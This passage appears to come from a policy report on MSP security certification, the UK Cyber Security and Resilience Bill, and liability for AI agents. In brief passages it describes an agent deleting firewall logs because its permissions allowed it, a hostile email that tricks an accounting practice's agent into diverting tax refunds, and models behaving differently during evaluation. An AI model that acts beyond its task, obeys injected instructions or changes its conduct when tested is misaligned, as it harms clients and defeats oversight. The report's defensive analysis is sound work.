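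MSPAlliance owns the standard, approves the audit firms and sells the platform MSPs use to prepare. Its staff also check an MSP's evidence before the auditor sees it, which probably saves everyone time. But an auditor who failed many of MSPAlliance's customers might worry about staying on the approved list. MSPAlliance also tells MSPs that it doesn't recommend GTIA's Trustmark or another rival, because neither runs compliance programs for other frameworks. That is an argument about convenience and doesn't show that MSPs certified under UCS are safer.

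Most MSPs take three to six months to get certified, according to MSPAlliance, and they have to renew every year. MSPAlliance doesn't publish prices or a directory of certified MSPs, so the owner of a dental clinic would have to ask an MSP for its report.

In *AI drives changes to MSP certification*, Vizard (2026) writes that it is unclear how many MSPs hold the certificate. The article appeared on a site run by Barracuda, a security company that sells through MSPs. Vizard adds that certification often requires new tools and processes, and MSPs can find the cost hard to justify because some customers don't value certification. If clients won't pay more for a certified MSP, certification gives a careful MSP little advantage over a careless one, even if the assessment is excellent.

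### Government advice on agents

Government agencies have published a good deal of advice on agents in 2026, but no agency checks whether anyone follows it. The most detailed is the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1. One of its hypothetical scenarios could easily happen at an MSP. An organization gives an agent broad access so that it can install updates on every computer. Someone asks it to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to do both.

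The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete them. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want organizations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is done. That would rule out the kind of secret that the vendor of the practice's agent keeps on its servers.

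The agencies are less encouraging about certification. They write that standards are immature and that gaps in today's tests make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible." Models may also behave differently during evaluation. AIUC-1 can still be useful, because tests can show that one agent is much easier to mislead than another. But such a certificate is better read as a comparison between products than as a promise that an agent can safely handle tax returns unsupervised.

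Small businesses have their own, shorter guides. In January, Australia and New Zealand published one on tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* (2026) lists the main risks as data leaks, unreliable or manipulated output, and supply chain weaknesses. In August the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that includes the cyber security center, published advice on agents. ASD (2026) tells individuals to use them only for low-risk tasks and to have a person approve what they do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to "start small" and plan for failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

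The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, is more enthusiastic about agents. Its guide *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) presents them as a way for small firms to automate complex work without hiring more staff. A firm that uses agents this way will soon be tempted to go beyond the low-risk tasks the governments have in mind, because riskier tasks such as updating customer records are the kind of work it would otherwise hire someone to do.

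For firms with an MSP, the most useful document may be a list of questions to ask it. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, points to such a list. Asking costs nothing, and it is informative if the MSP can't answer. But an owner who asks whether the MSP limits its agents' permissions will nearly always be told "yes," and then has to decide whether to believe it.

### GTIA's Managed Intelligence Alliance

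The trade association GTIA launched the Managed Intelligence Alliance in October 2026 to develop standards for AI services that MSPs sell to small and medium-sized businesses. One question behind the alliance is whether the MSP, the vendor or the customer should be accountable when an AI system that the MSP manages goes wrong. ChannelBuzz.ca's *Who's accountable when managed AI goes wrong?* (2026) notes that there is no standard answer yet.

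The idea came from the distributor Pax8 before GTIA took it on, according to Monterie (2026), in *GTIA lanceert alliantie voor veilige inzet van ai door msp’s*. Pax8 is the charter member, and one of its vice presidents, Rob Rae, chairs the alliance. Lagonsin (2026), in *GTIA launches managed intelligence alliance for SMB AI*, lists ten founding members:

- Microsoft
- CrowdStrike and Cynet, which sell security products
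- NinjaOne, which makes a remote management tool
- Rev.io, which sells billing software
- CMIT Solutions, F1 Information Technologies, Lyra, New Charter and Sourcepass, which provide IT services or own firms that do

The alliance plans technical specifications for how data moves between products, minimum requirements for providers, accreditation, and research. GTIA says it will publish the standards and accreditation frameworks openly and free of charge.

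The alliance held its first meeting on November 23. An executive council of 11 vendors and MSPs sets its direction. Under the council, a technical steering committee will do most of the work through an estimated eight to twelve groups, which the alliance should announce early in 2027. The alliance's director, Carlo Tortora Brayda, hopes for a first standard around October 2027 and real adoption in the six months after that. He plans to build on ISO 42001 and the work of NIST, the US standards institute, but told ChannelBuzz.ca that neither was designed for the relationship between an MSP and a small business.

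That description of the gap is fair, since no existing scheme covers how an MSP should connect a third-party agent to sixty tenants. But on this timetable the standard can't help most firms before 2028, and MSPs are already selling agents.

Another worry is that vendors help write rules that affect their own products. Six of the eleven charter and founding members sell products to MSPs or through them. A rule that agents should use delegated permissions wherever possible, so that each can reach only one person's mail, would make the accounting practice safer. But it would cause problems for vendors whose agents work at night with nobody signed in. A rule that every MSP must manage its agents from a central console would be much more popular, because several members could sell the console.

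The alliance reasonably replies that it expects MSPs to make up most of the technical committee, with members from different regions. Every GTIA member can comment on drafts, and MSPs that want to help write them can join the committee. Vendors also need some involvement, because only they can change which permissions their agents request. A standard written without Microsoft might require settings that Microsoft 365 doesn't have.

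A majority of MSPs would limit the vendors' influence, but MSPs have interests too. They would have to pay for whatever the standard requires, and they would probably prefer that it put most of the responsibility on vendors and clients. The eleven members include no insurers and no one representing the dental clinics and law offices that will use the agents. Insurers would have a financial reason to ask whether a requirement prevents losses. Giving these groups a few seats would be an easy improvement, and the alliance has nearly a year to do it.

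### Who may call themselves an MSP

GTIA, the industry's trade association, has a separate project on a more basic problem, that anybody can start an MSP. In *Who qualifies to be an MSP?* (Horton, 2026), GTIA's chief executive, Dan Wensley, says that MSPs hold the keys to their customers' data and must keep it secure, "but there is no way to measure the effectiveness of that." His admission is consistent with the claim that small firms cannot judge what they buy.

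In August 2026, GTIA and Texas A&M University announced the Consortium for Responsible IT Services. It is meant to lead to a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry sets rules for its own members. The consortium will also help develop the alliance's accreditation program. Wensley expects the requirements to cover matters such as the technology an MSP uses and how well it operates, but GTIA's members have not yet decided the details. Horton reports that the full framework will take two to three years.

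In a press release carried by IT Business Net, *GTIA Advances Trusted AI, Strengthens Self-Governance, and Expands Global Community* (2026), GTIA describes the project as self-regulation "before external regulation." The first executive members are Pax8, New Charter and The 20, two of which also belong to the alliance. GTIA would become the self-regulatory organization and would then have to discipline the companies whose interests it represents.

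Self-regulation can still work if losing membership has serious consequences. Doctors and lawyers take their professional bodies seriously because, in many countries, they can't practice without a license. An MSP expelled from GTIA could carry on as before, unless its clients or insurers cared about membership or a law required it.

### Whether certified firms are safer

The best-known evidence against certification comes from websites. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared sites that had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, with sites that didn't. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that looked for problems such as malicious downloads and floods of junk email to people who signed up. About 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

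Dubious sites had more to gain from a TRUSTe seal than famous sites that customers already trusted, and TRUSTe certified them without much checking. The seal itself didn't make them worse. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter conditions, were slightly more trustworthy than average. An MSP's badge can likewise mislead if careless firms can get it cheaply, as economic theory predicts. A full SOC 2 examination costs far more than a web seal did, but a high price keeps careless firms out only if the assessor is willing to fail them.

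*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) tested the controls behind the Cyber Essentials badge against 200 known flaws, using the networks of four small and medium-sized firms as models. With the controls in place, the firms were fully or partly protected against nearly all of the attacks, which is a strong result for an inexpensive scheme.

But Such and colleagues assumed that a firm had actually taken the precautions, whereas a certificate shows only that it satisfied an assessor. They also studied attacks that use known flaws and widely available tools. The precautions would do little against an undiscovered flaw or a vendor's stolen credential.

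Evidence from users of Cyber Essentials is positive but harder to interpret. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024), 82 percent of users were confident that the scheme protected them against common threats. They had paid for it and most couldn't see the attacks it stopped, so this figure mainly measures satisfaction. The government also cites insurance data in which organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92 percent fewer claims.

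The controls alone are unlikely to have caused a 92 percent drop. About 58 percent of Coalition's claims involved hijacked email or fraudulent transfers. If other insurers see a similar mix, preventing every other kind of claim would reduce the total by only 42 percent. To reach 92 percent, the controls would also have to prevent about 86 percent of the email and transfer claims. Two-step login stops many account hijackings, but it doesn't stop a bookkeeper from paying a convincing fake invoice.

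Some of the difference is therefore probably due to the kind of firm that gets certified. An owner who seeks Cyber Essentials certification may also be more likely to phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. Many small UK firms also get free insurance with the certificate, and if the comparison includes them, some may have forgotten that they could claim.

A fairer test would offer free certification to a random half of a few thousand MSPs, then compare losses among the clients of both halves. The comparison would have to include MSPs that declined the offer, because they might be the careless ones. A third group could get the same help with security but no certificate. If its clients had equally low losses, the security controls would explain the benefit, and the certificate would be useful only for attracting customers.

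### The allegations against Delve

A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. Delve, a US startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar assessments. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of producing fake assessments.

DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms signed without checking. More than 99 percent of Delve's customers supposedly went through the same two firms in six months. DeepDelver also alleges that their own employer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any work, and that more than half of those measures were never in place.

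Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It said that the board minutes were templates that customers are supposed to edit, and that similar wording is normal because companies use the same standard controls. Delve had more than 1,700 customers by then.

Kaushik was more apologetic in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing as chief executive that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation involved in audits, and offering customers free repeat audits. But Kaushik also blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" by an attacker who had bought the service under false pretenses and stolen internal data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts,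 accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, which had backed the company, removed Delve from its directory.

None of this proves fraud. DeepDelver is anonymous, and Delve says the posts take material out of context. But stolen documents can be genuine, and Kaushik's account implies that at least the leaked spreadsheet of audits is. It is also hard to see why Delve would drop some of its auditors if they were all as reliable as its first response suggested.

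According to DeepDelver, the customer adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. DeepDelver also says Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a security test. A customer that mainly wants a report to show to its own customers has little reason to complain about an easy audit.

Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a similar problem in the American accounting profession. It doesn't mention Delve, but it reports that some accounting firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms. A firm's SOC 2 reports don't meet professional standards if they all have the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This partly answers Delve's point about templates, because even if two companies reasonably use the same list of controls, their auditors shouldn't find identical risks.

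Accounting firms review each other's work, and the profession's institute, the AICPA, has told reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When something seems wrong, reviewers often compare about five. The owner of an accounting practice who asks the agent's vendor for its SOC 2 report gets only one, and a copied report can look fine by itself. A distributor that collects reports from hundreds of vendors could compare them much more easily. Pax8 could offer this as a useful service to MSPs, although it might have to remove some of its own suppliers.

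### What a certificate would have caught in 2026

Even an honestly earned certificate would have protected firms against some of this year's break-ins better than others. It would have helped least in the first days of the N-central attacks, when attackers were already using the flaw before a fix existed. Cyber Essentials gives firms 14 days to install a fix for a serious flaw, so an MSP with an unpatched server could have passed an assessment that week.

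A rule that consoles must be reachable only from known locations would have helped more, because it protects them even before anyone discovers the flaw. Cyber Essentials requires firms to justify the services they open to the internet, but an MSP can easily justify an open console if its technicians work from home.

The ScreenConnect attacks in the fall are a better case for certification. Some technicians were using old versions weeks after the fix, which breaks the 14-day rule. An assessor who found the forgotten add-on from the SCKit attack, with its key left blank, should have failed the MSP. The regular reviews of access and suppliers that UCS requires might have led someone to remove the add-on before the attack.

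An assessor who checks on a single day can miss a temporary problem. If a technician's software is out of date for two months of the year and the assessor checks it on one random day, the chance of catching the problem is about one in six. A SOC 2 Type 2 examination is better in this respect because it covers a period, but the accountants look at samples and may never ask about add-ons.

An MSP's certificate couldn't have prevented the theft of ConnectWise's backup credential, because the failure was at ConnectWise. An audit of ConnectWise might have found the test accounts without two-factor authentication if it had covered the test environment, though nobody has established that the attackers got in through those accounts. A standard could have required MSPs to review their suppliers, so that fewer clients still had an old backup application that nobody used.

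Some attacks succeed even when a security control is working properly. The Cyber Express describes a break-in that Microsoft disclosed in May, in which attackers posing as IT support phoned or messaged employees and persuaded them to approve sign-in requests. The attackers then reset the employees' passwords and registered devices of their own. The employees had two-step login, so an assessor checking for it would have been satisfied.

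Limited permissions then stopped these attackers from adding their own credentials to one application and from using the identities of some cloud computers to reach stored passwords. But one stolen account had full control over another password store, and within four minutes the attackers had read dozens of secrets. Checking which accounts could open that store would have been much easier for an assessor than predicting whether an employee would believe a caller.

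The same applies to agents. An assessor doing a yearly audit can't predict when an agent will make a bad guess, as the one at PocketOS did, but can find the token that would let the agent delete a live database. To find it, the assessor has to check actual permissions in a sample of clients' tenants, not just read a policy that says permissions should be limited.

Some checks don't need to wait for an audit. Shadowserver found the exposed N-central servers by scanning the internet. A certification scheme could scan its members' consoles every week and suspend the certificate of any MSP that left one exposed.

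## Laws that regulate service providers

MSPs can choose whether to get certified, but they would have to comply with a law. The United Kingdom is close to passing one that covers MSPs directly. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) acknowledges that the country currently has no rules on the security of managed services.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend 2018 regulations that already cover services such as power, water, hospitals and cloud computing. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, calls it the biggest reform of British cyber security law in nearly a decade. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The House of Lords then amended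 it, and the Commons considered the amendments on November 24. As of early December the bill is not yet law, and the Lords will take it up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

MSPs will not have new duties as soon as the bill passes. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* explains that a few parts take effect at once or in the second month, but the rules for MSPs need further regulations, which ministers will write after a consultation. MSPs then get three months to register. A dental clinic that hires an MSP early in 2027 will probably get no protection from the bill.

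The European Union has had similar trouble turning a law into working rules. Its second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) entered into force in January 2023 and covers more organizations than the directive it replaced. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), some member states still hadn't put it into national law in November 2025.

### What an MSP would have to do

The UK bill defines a managed service as the ongoing management of a customer's IT systems, under a contract, by a company that connects to those systems. Support, monitoring and administration all count, whether done on site or remotely. A foreign MSP with British customers would need a representative in the UK.

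Each MSP in scope would have to register with the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems it relies on. It would have to notify the regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also have to tell any customers who had probably been harmed. The maximum fine would be higher than under the 2018 regulations, and regulators would consider an MSP's size and past conduct when setting fines.

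"Appropriate and proportionate" will remain vague until ministers write the detailed rules. The rules could require MSPs to restrict access to their consoles and keep separate credentials for each client, or they could require only a written policy on both, which an MSP could write without following.

### Most MSPs are too small to be covered

The duties would apply only to medium and large MSPs. Frontier Economics' *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), commissioned by the UK government, found 12,867 active MSPs in the UK. Of these, 977 had at least 50 employees in the UK and more than €10 million in turnover. Including MSPs with 50 employees and unknown turnover raises the number to 1,214. On those figures, 91 to 92 percent of MSPs in the UK would have no duties under the bill.

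The exempt share depends on whether the law counts staff abroad. If it does, as many as 2,381 MSPs could be in scope, and the exempt share falls to about 81 percent. Frontier Economics also counted as in scope only firms that exceed both the staff and turnover limits. But it defines a small firm as one below both limits, so its count would leave out an MSP with 30 employees and €15 million in turnover, even though that firm isn't small.

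Other features of the study bias it in the opposite direction. It left out sole traders, who fall below the threshold even if they look after twenty shops. It found its MSPs by searching company websites for some 650 keywords, so it probably included a few companies that barely manage anyone's IT. None of this changes the broad result that 89 percent of the MSPs whose size Frontier Economics could establish were small or micro firms. An earlier study, the UK government's *Research on UK managed service providers*, similarly estimated that just over 9,800 MSPs would be exempt.

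The bill's reach looks much broader when measured by revenue. Frontier Economics estimates that 321 large providers earn 86 percent of the sector's revenue. It had revenue data for only 12 percent of the companies, so the estimate may understate what small MSPs earn, but a few large companies clearly earn most of the revenue.

Small businesses mostly don't use those big companies. The ten largest by headcount include IBM, BT and Tata Consultancy, which have little reason to want a client with twelve employees. The accounting practice's MSP, with its eight technicians, would be exempt. Some medium-sized MSPs serve thousands of small businesses, and those clients would benefit. Nobody seems to have counted how many small firms have a regulated MSP and how many have an exempt one, but the firms least able to check their MSP are probably the most likely to have an exempt one.

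The exemption makes more sense given that the government is trying to protect services its summary describes as "so essential, that their disruption would affect our daily lives." Its examples are a 2024 break-in through an MSP that exposed the payroll data of about 270,000 current and former members of the armed forces, and an attack on a laboratory company that led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. A law office losing its files for a week is not a disruption of that kind, even if sixty offices lose theirs at the same time.

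Regulators could still bring a small MSP within the law's scope by designating it a "critical supplier" if losing it would seriously disrupt an essential, digital or managed service. This might apply to a six-person company that runs a hospital's appointment system, but is unlikely to apply to one that serves only dentists and florists.

### Who would be responsible for the practice's agent

Several companies affect whether the accounting practice's agent is safe, and the bill would treat them very differently. The table applies the government's definitions and examples to each company. No court or regulator has tested these interpretations.

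| Company | What it does for the agent | Likely position under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Accepts the permissions and manages the practice's systems | Provides a managed service, but exempt if small |
| Integrator that does no later management | Connects the agent to the records program, then leaves | Not a managed service |
| Distributor | Sells the subscription and never connects to the practice | Not a managed service |
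| Agent's vendor | Runs the agent and holds the secret that opens clients' mailboxes | Unclear; selling software as a product is not a managed service, but a hosted agent might count as cloud computing |
| Model developer | Supplies the model | Unclear |
| Accounting practice | Uses the agent | Not an essential service |

Under these laws, an MSP that connects an agent and then looks after it could have duties, while an integrator that only connects the same agent, with the same permissions, would have none. The second arrangement is probably more dangerous, because nobody will notice if the vendor changes the agent or the client turns off the review screen.

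Even an MSP large enough to be in scope might have no duty to report an agent's mistake. Ministers have yet to decide how serious an incident must be before an MSP has to report it. Forty wrong bank account numbers could be a disaster for one small practice without coming close to a significant incident for the MSP.

Members of Parliament noticed the uncertainty about AI. In February 2026 the Conservative technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should state whether the incident involved a new kind of failure in an autonomous machine-learning system (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This would have included failures that a safeguard stopped in time. It is a good idea, because a near miss at one MSP may be the only warning other MSPs get.

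In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains that the amendment was meant to find out whether the bill already covered large language models and chatbots. The need to ask suggests that the bill's text is unclear on this point.

The government then proposed its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later regulations would again set the details. Learning from incidents would be useful, but it would not in itself give MSPs rules on which permissions an agent may have.

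### Whether a warning would arrive in time

The 24-hour deadline is short for a regulation, but these attacks can be over much sooner. SCKit reached all its known victims in about 90 minutes, so a report the next day could not have helped them. It might still have helped the clients of an MSP that the attackers had not reached yet.

Customers could wait longer than the regulator to hear about an incident. According to Business Quarter, an MSP has 72 hours to file its full report, and its duty to tell customers comes after that. In October, MSPs began to hear about the theft of ConnectWise's credential within about two days of the company noticing a problem. The bill's deadlines would have let a company wait three days or longer, so they wouldn't have sped up that warning, though they would stop a provider from keeping quiet for a month.

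Early reports could help more through the National Cyber Security Centre, which would receive them at the same time as the regulator. If one MSP had reported strange activity on its N-central server on the first day, the center could have told all other MSPs to restrict access to theirs. Exempting nine in ten MSPs weakens this system, because the first victim may not have to report.

The present rules produce very few reports. Companies covered by the 2018 regulations reported 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the government's assessment of the bill's costs and benefits. Companies had to report only incidents that seriously disrupted a service, so they would not have had to report an attacker quietly copying a client's mail. The bill would also require reports of incidents that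 could cause serious harm but have not yet done so.

However, the reporting deadline runs only from when the MSP becomes aware of an incident. An MSP that doesn't watch its console outside working hours may not discover a Friday break-in until Monday, if at all. An MSP that misses incidents would report fewer of them than a more careful competitor, so a regulator should not treat few reports as a sign of good security.

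A warning also has to look genuine. A criminal could easily send a florist an email saying that its IT provider has had a security incident and that everyone should change their passwords. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46 percent of UK adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was real. Exclaimer benefits from that finding, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand is sensible. For a small MSP, that could be a phone call from a technician the business owner already knows.

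### Whether regulation costs too much

The most obvious objection to regulating MSPs is the cost. DSIT's central estimates imply that an MSP would pay about £73,000 once and £93,000 every year, excluding the cost of reporting incidents. Nearly all of the one-time cost is for physical security, and nearly all of the yearly cost is for security staff and outside help.

The yearly cost would be about 1 percent of turnover for an MSP just above the threshold, with €10 million in turnover. The same cost would be 9 percent for an MSP with £1 million in turnover. Split among sixty clients, it would be about £1,550 each, which many florists would refuse to pay. If the law covered small MSPs on these terms, some would probably close or sell to larger ones, and some of their clients would end up with no MSP.

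These estimates are rough, though. DSIT used the same figures for a company with 50 employees as for IBM. It took them mainly from surveys of digital service providers, such as online marketplaces and cloud companies, and the physical security figure comes from a 2020 review. An MSP that keeps its tools in someone else's cloud may need to spend little more on physical security. A small MSP should also spend less than a large one if regulators take the word "proportionate" seriously.

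It will be hard to tell whether the law drives MSPs out of business. Frontier Economics finds that about 500 new MSPs registered each year between 2010 and 2020, but fewer than 200 a year have registered since 2022. The decline began before the bill existed, so a shortage of new MSPs in 2029 would not be enough to show that the law was responsible. The threshold could also give an MSP with 48 employees a reason not to hire two more.

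DSIT's main argument for the bill is that it would pay for itself if it prevented enough attacks. DSIT estimates that the bill would cost MSPs and data centers £120 million a year and that an attack costs about £1.1 million, so the law would have to prevent 109 attacks a year to break even. The bill would newly regulate about 850 companies in the two groups, so it would have to prevent an attack on roughly one in eight of them every year.

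That is a demanding target. The £1.1 million is an estimate for large companies, but many of the MSPs in scope are medium-sized and would lose less. DSIT notes that 6,000 large British businesses had a breach or attack in 2024, but that figure includes failed attempts. DSIT also multiplies the cost of an attack by the number of newly regulated businesses to get £943 million, and compares this with the law's annual cost. The comparison would show a benefit only if every one of those businesses would otherwise have a costly attack each year and the law prevented all of those attacks.

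But the calculation leaves out the harm to MSPs' clients, which is the main reason to regulate MSPs. If each attack on an MSP also cost its clients £1.1 million in total, the law would need to prevent only about 55 attacks a year. An attack on an MSP with hundreds of clients could easily cause losses on that scale. DSIT acknowledges that the benefits would spread beyond the regulated companies but puts no figure on them, so its analysis can't show whether the bill is worth the money.

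### Paperwork and enforcement

Critics of regulation also worry that MSPs will fill in forms instead of improving their security, but DSIT estimates that proving compliance will cost each MSP £519 a year, less than 1 percent of the total cost. That estimate rests partly on the assumption that the work takes 24 hours of lawyers' and managers' time, which looks optimistic for a company that has to document its access to hundreds of clients.

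Experience with the 2018 regulations partly supports each side. The government's 2020 review found that they were raising security standards, but that different sectors applied the regulations inconsistently. A second review in 2022 called them vital and in need of an update. In both reviews, the government was assessing its own rules, and neither review covered MSPs.

DSIT argues that voluntary measures haven't worked, because only 12 percent of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials or the government's other main security guidance. This shows that few businesses know about the schemes, but they may still help those who use them. Stronger evidence comes from Frontier Economics, which found that only a quarter of MSPs mentioned any security or similar accreditation on their websites. A company that had one would normally want customers to see it.

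The practical effect of the new rules will depend on how the Information Commission uses its powers. It could demand information from an MSP before anything has gone wrong. For example, it could usefully ask for a list of every application with access to clients' tenants, with the date when someone last checked that each was still needed. An MSP would have to do some of the work that ConnectWise's customers had to do in a hurry in October to produce that list.

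The bill would also let regulators recover their full costs from the companies they oversee. These fees should pay for people to do such checks, but would add to MSPs' costs.

### Regulating the toolmakers

Since small MSPs can't easily afford to comply with regulation, it may be better to start by regulating the companies whose products they share. A flaw in N-able's N-central put the clients of exempt and regulated MSPs at equal risk, and one fix protected both. A rule that made N-able's software safer would help small businesses even if their MSPs didn't know about the bill.

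The bill would not treat these companies as MSPs merely for selling software, even if they sometimes install updates remotely. But regulators could designate suppliers as critical to the MSPs they oversee, and the vendor of a remote management tool that many of those MSPs use seems a reasonable candidate. The vendor of a widely used agent could also be designated. Ministers would have to decide what duties such a supplier has. A deadline for fixing serious flaws would be a good start, because Kaseya's fix came too late in 2021.

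DSIT expects regulators to designate between 56 and 130 suppliers to essential services such as hospitals and power companies, but has no estimate for small cloud companies and MSPs. The power to designate suppliers can't take effect until ministers have written the duties. A British regulator may also struggle to make an American software company work faster. It would have some leverage, because regulated MSPs have to manage the risks in the systems they use, and a software company that ignored the regulator could lose its largest British customers.

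## Contracts, lawsuits and insurance

Most small MSPs would have no duties under the UK bill, so a client that loses money has to rely on its contract, the courts or an insurer. Suppose a hostile email tricks the accounting practice's agent into putting a thief's bank details in forty customer records. The practice then files forty tax returns, and $80,000 in refunds goes to the thief. The practice spends $20,000 tracing the problem and correcting the records (all figures are invented).

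The MSP accepted the agent's permissions, the vendor wrote the agent's instructions, and the developer's model acted on the email. But their contracts would probably leave most of the $100,000 loss with the practice and its customers.

### Liability caps and excluded losses

MSPs can use contract templates. Scott & Scott's *Master Services Agreement Templates for MSPs* offers one that the law firm says it "designed to protect the MSP from a variety of liability risks." Scott & Scott's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a template for AI services. At least one provider uses it, in Preferred Office's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Ace Cloud Hosting's *Master Services Agreement* is an example of a provider's main contract.

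The table compares these with the business terms of two model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's terms are from its *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Service Specific Terms*, and OpenAI's are from its *Service terms* (2026) and a 2025 version of its services agreement.

| Company | Most it would normally pay | Losses it excludes | Customer's responsibility for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Cloud Hosting | Six months' fees | Lost profits, lost data, business interruption and other indirect losses | Uses AI at its own risk |
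| Scott & Scott (template) | Depends on the MSP's main contract | Problems from security breaches, AI "hallucinations" and unpredictable AI behavior | Must regularly check what the AI produces |
| Anthropic | Twelve months' fees; $1,000 or less for trial versions | Lost profits and data, even if Anthropic was negligent | Must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and need human review |
| OpenAI | Twelve months' payments, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully | Lost profits and other indirect losses, with some exceptions | Answers for what agents do on its behalf and must supervise them |

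If the practice had Ace Cloud Hosting's contract and paid $150 per employee per month, the cap would be $10,800. That is about 11 percent of the practice's loss, and close to the $10,000 cap at which the MSP in the earlier example had no reason to pay for a night watch.

The practice might not get even that much. The MSP could argue that the stolen refunds were an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. The practice would have six months to make a claim from when it should reasonably have discovered the fault. An arbitrator in Delaware would then decide, and the loser would pay the winner's legal fees.

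The sentence about using AI "at its own risk" would probably apply to the practice's agent, even though the MSP sold and connected it. It would apply less clearly to an agent the MSP uses to answer support tickets, because the client doesn't use that agent.

In Scott & Scott's template, the MSP promises "robust security measures" but disclaims responsibility for security breaches. A client's lawyer might find a gap in the disclaimer, because the list of exclusions begins by excusing "failures to provide Services." An agent that sends forty refunds to a thief has arguably provided the service, though very badly, so the exclusion might not apply.

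These caps aren't unreasonable in themselves. An MSP that earns $1,800 a month from a client can't promise to cover every loss the client might suffer, and a model developer may not know whether its model is writing slogans or changing bank details. But losses above the caps fall on the client, which knows the least about the agent.

Larger clients can negotiate their contracts with providers. Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* (2024) discusses providers that ask clients to cover claims arising from the provider's own work. If the provider won't drop this term, the law firm suggests an exception for the provider's own breaches. A small business such as a florist is unlikely to have a lawyer who would ask for this exception.

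The practice also has no contract with the model developer, only with the MSP and perhaps the vendor. Under xAI's business agreement, when a company builds xAI's models into a product, the product's users have no direct contract with xAI, and the company is responsible to xAI for them.

Even the vendor could recover little from the developer. Suppose it pays the developer $240,000 a year and has 2,000 customers. If a fault in the model harmed all of them, a liability cap of twelve months' fees would come to $120 per customer.

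### The practice's own customers

The customers whose refunds disappeared would probably hold the practice responsible first, because they know it and pay it. The practice couldn't simply blame the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

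The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The tribunal reasoned that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would include the practice and the vendor, and probably an MSP that configured the agent.

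Under AB 316, a customer still has to prove a valid claim, and a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or shares the blame with someone else. The law also doesn't change liability caps, so the practice could owe its customers $80,000 and recover only $10,800 from its MSP.

### Why negligence claims often fail

A client might try to get around the cap by suing for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, instead of for breach of contract. In many American states, the economic loss rule blocks this when the client has lost only money. If a technician accepts a bad permission and the loss is purely financial, a court will often say that the contract decides who pays. The rule does not stop a receptionist from suing for negligence if a technician drops a server and injures them.

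The usual justification for the rule is that the two businesses could have agreed on who bears such losses and priced the contract to match. That is more plausible for Clorox and its IT contractor than for a florist who clicked "accept" on a provider's terms. The rule varies by state, and a claim may survive if the provider committed fraud or had a duty that didn't come from the contract.

A burglar alarm case shows how the rule works with a liability cap. In 2002, burglars broke into a Colorado warehouse belonging to the distributor Core-Mark and started a fire. According to Midpage, the alarm company's contract limited its liability to half a year's monitoring fees or $500, whichever was less. The trial court dismissed the negligence claims under the economic loss rule, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's copy of the later opinion.

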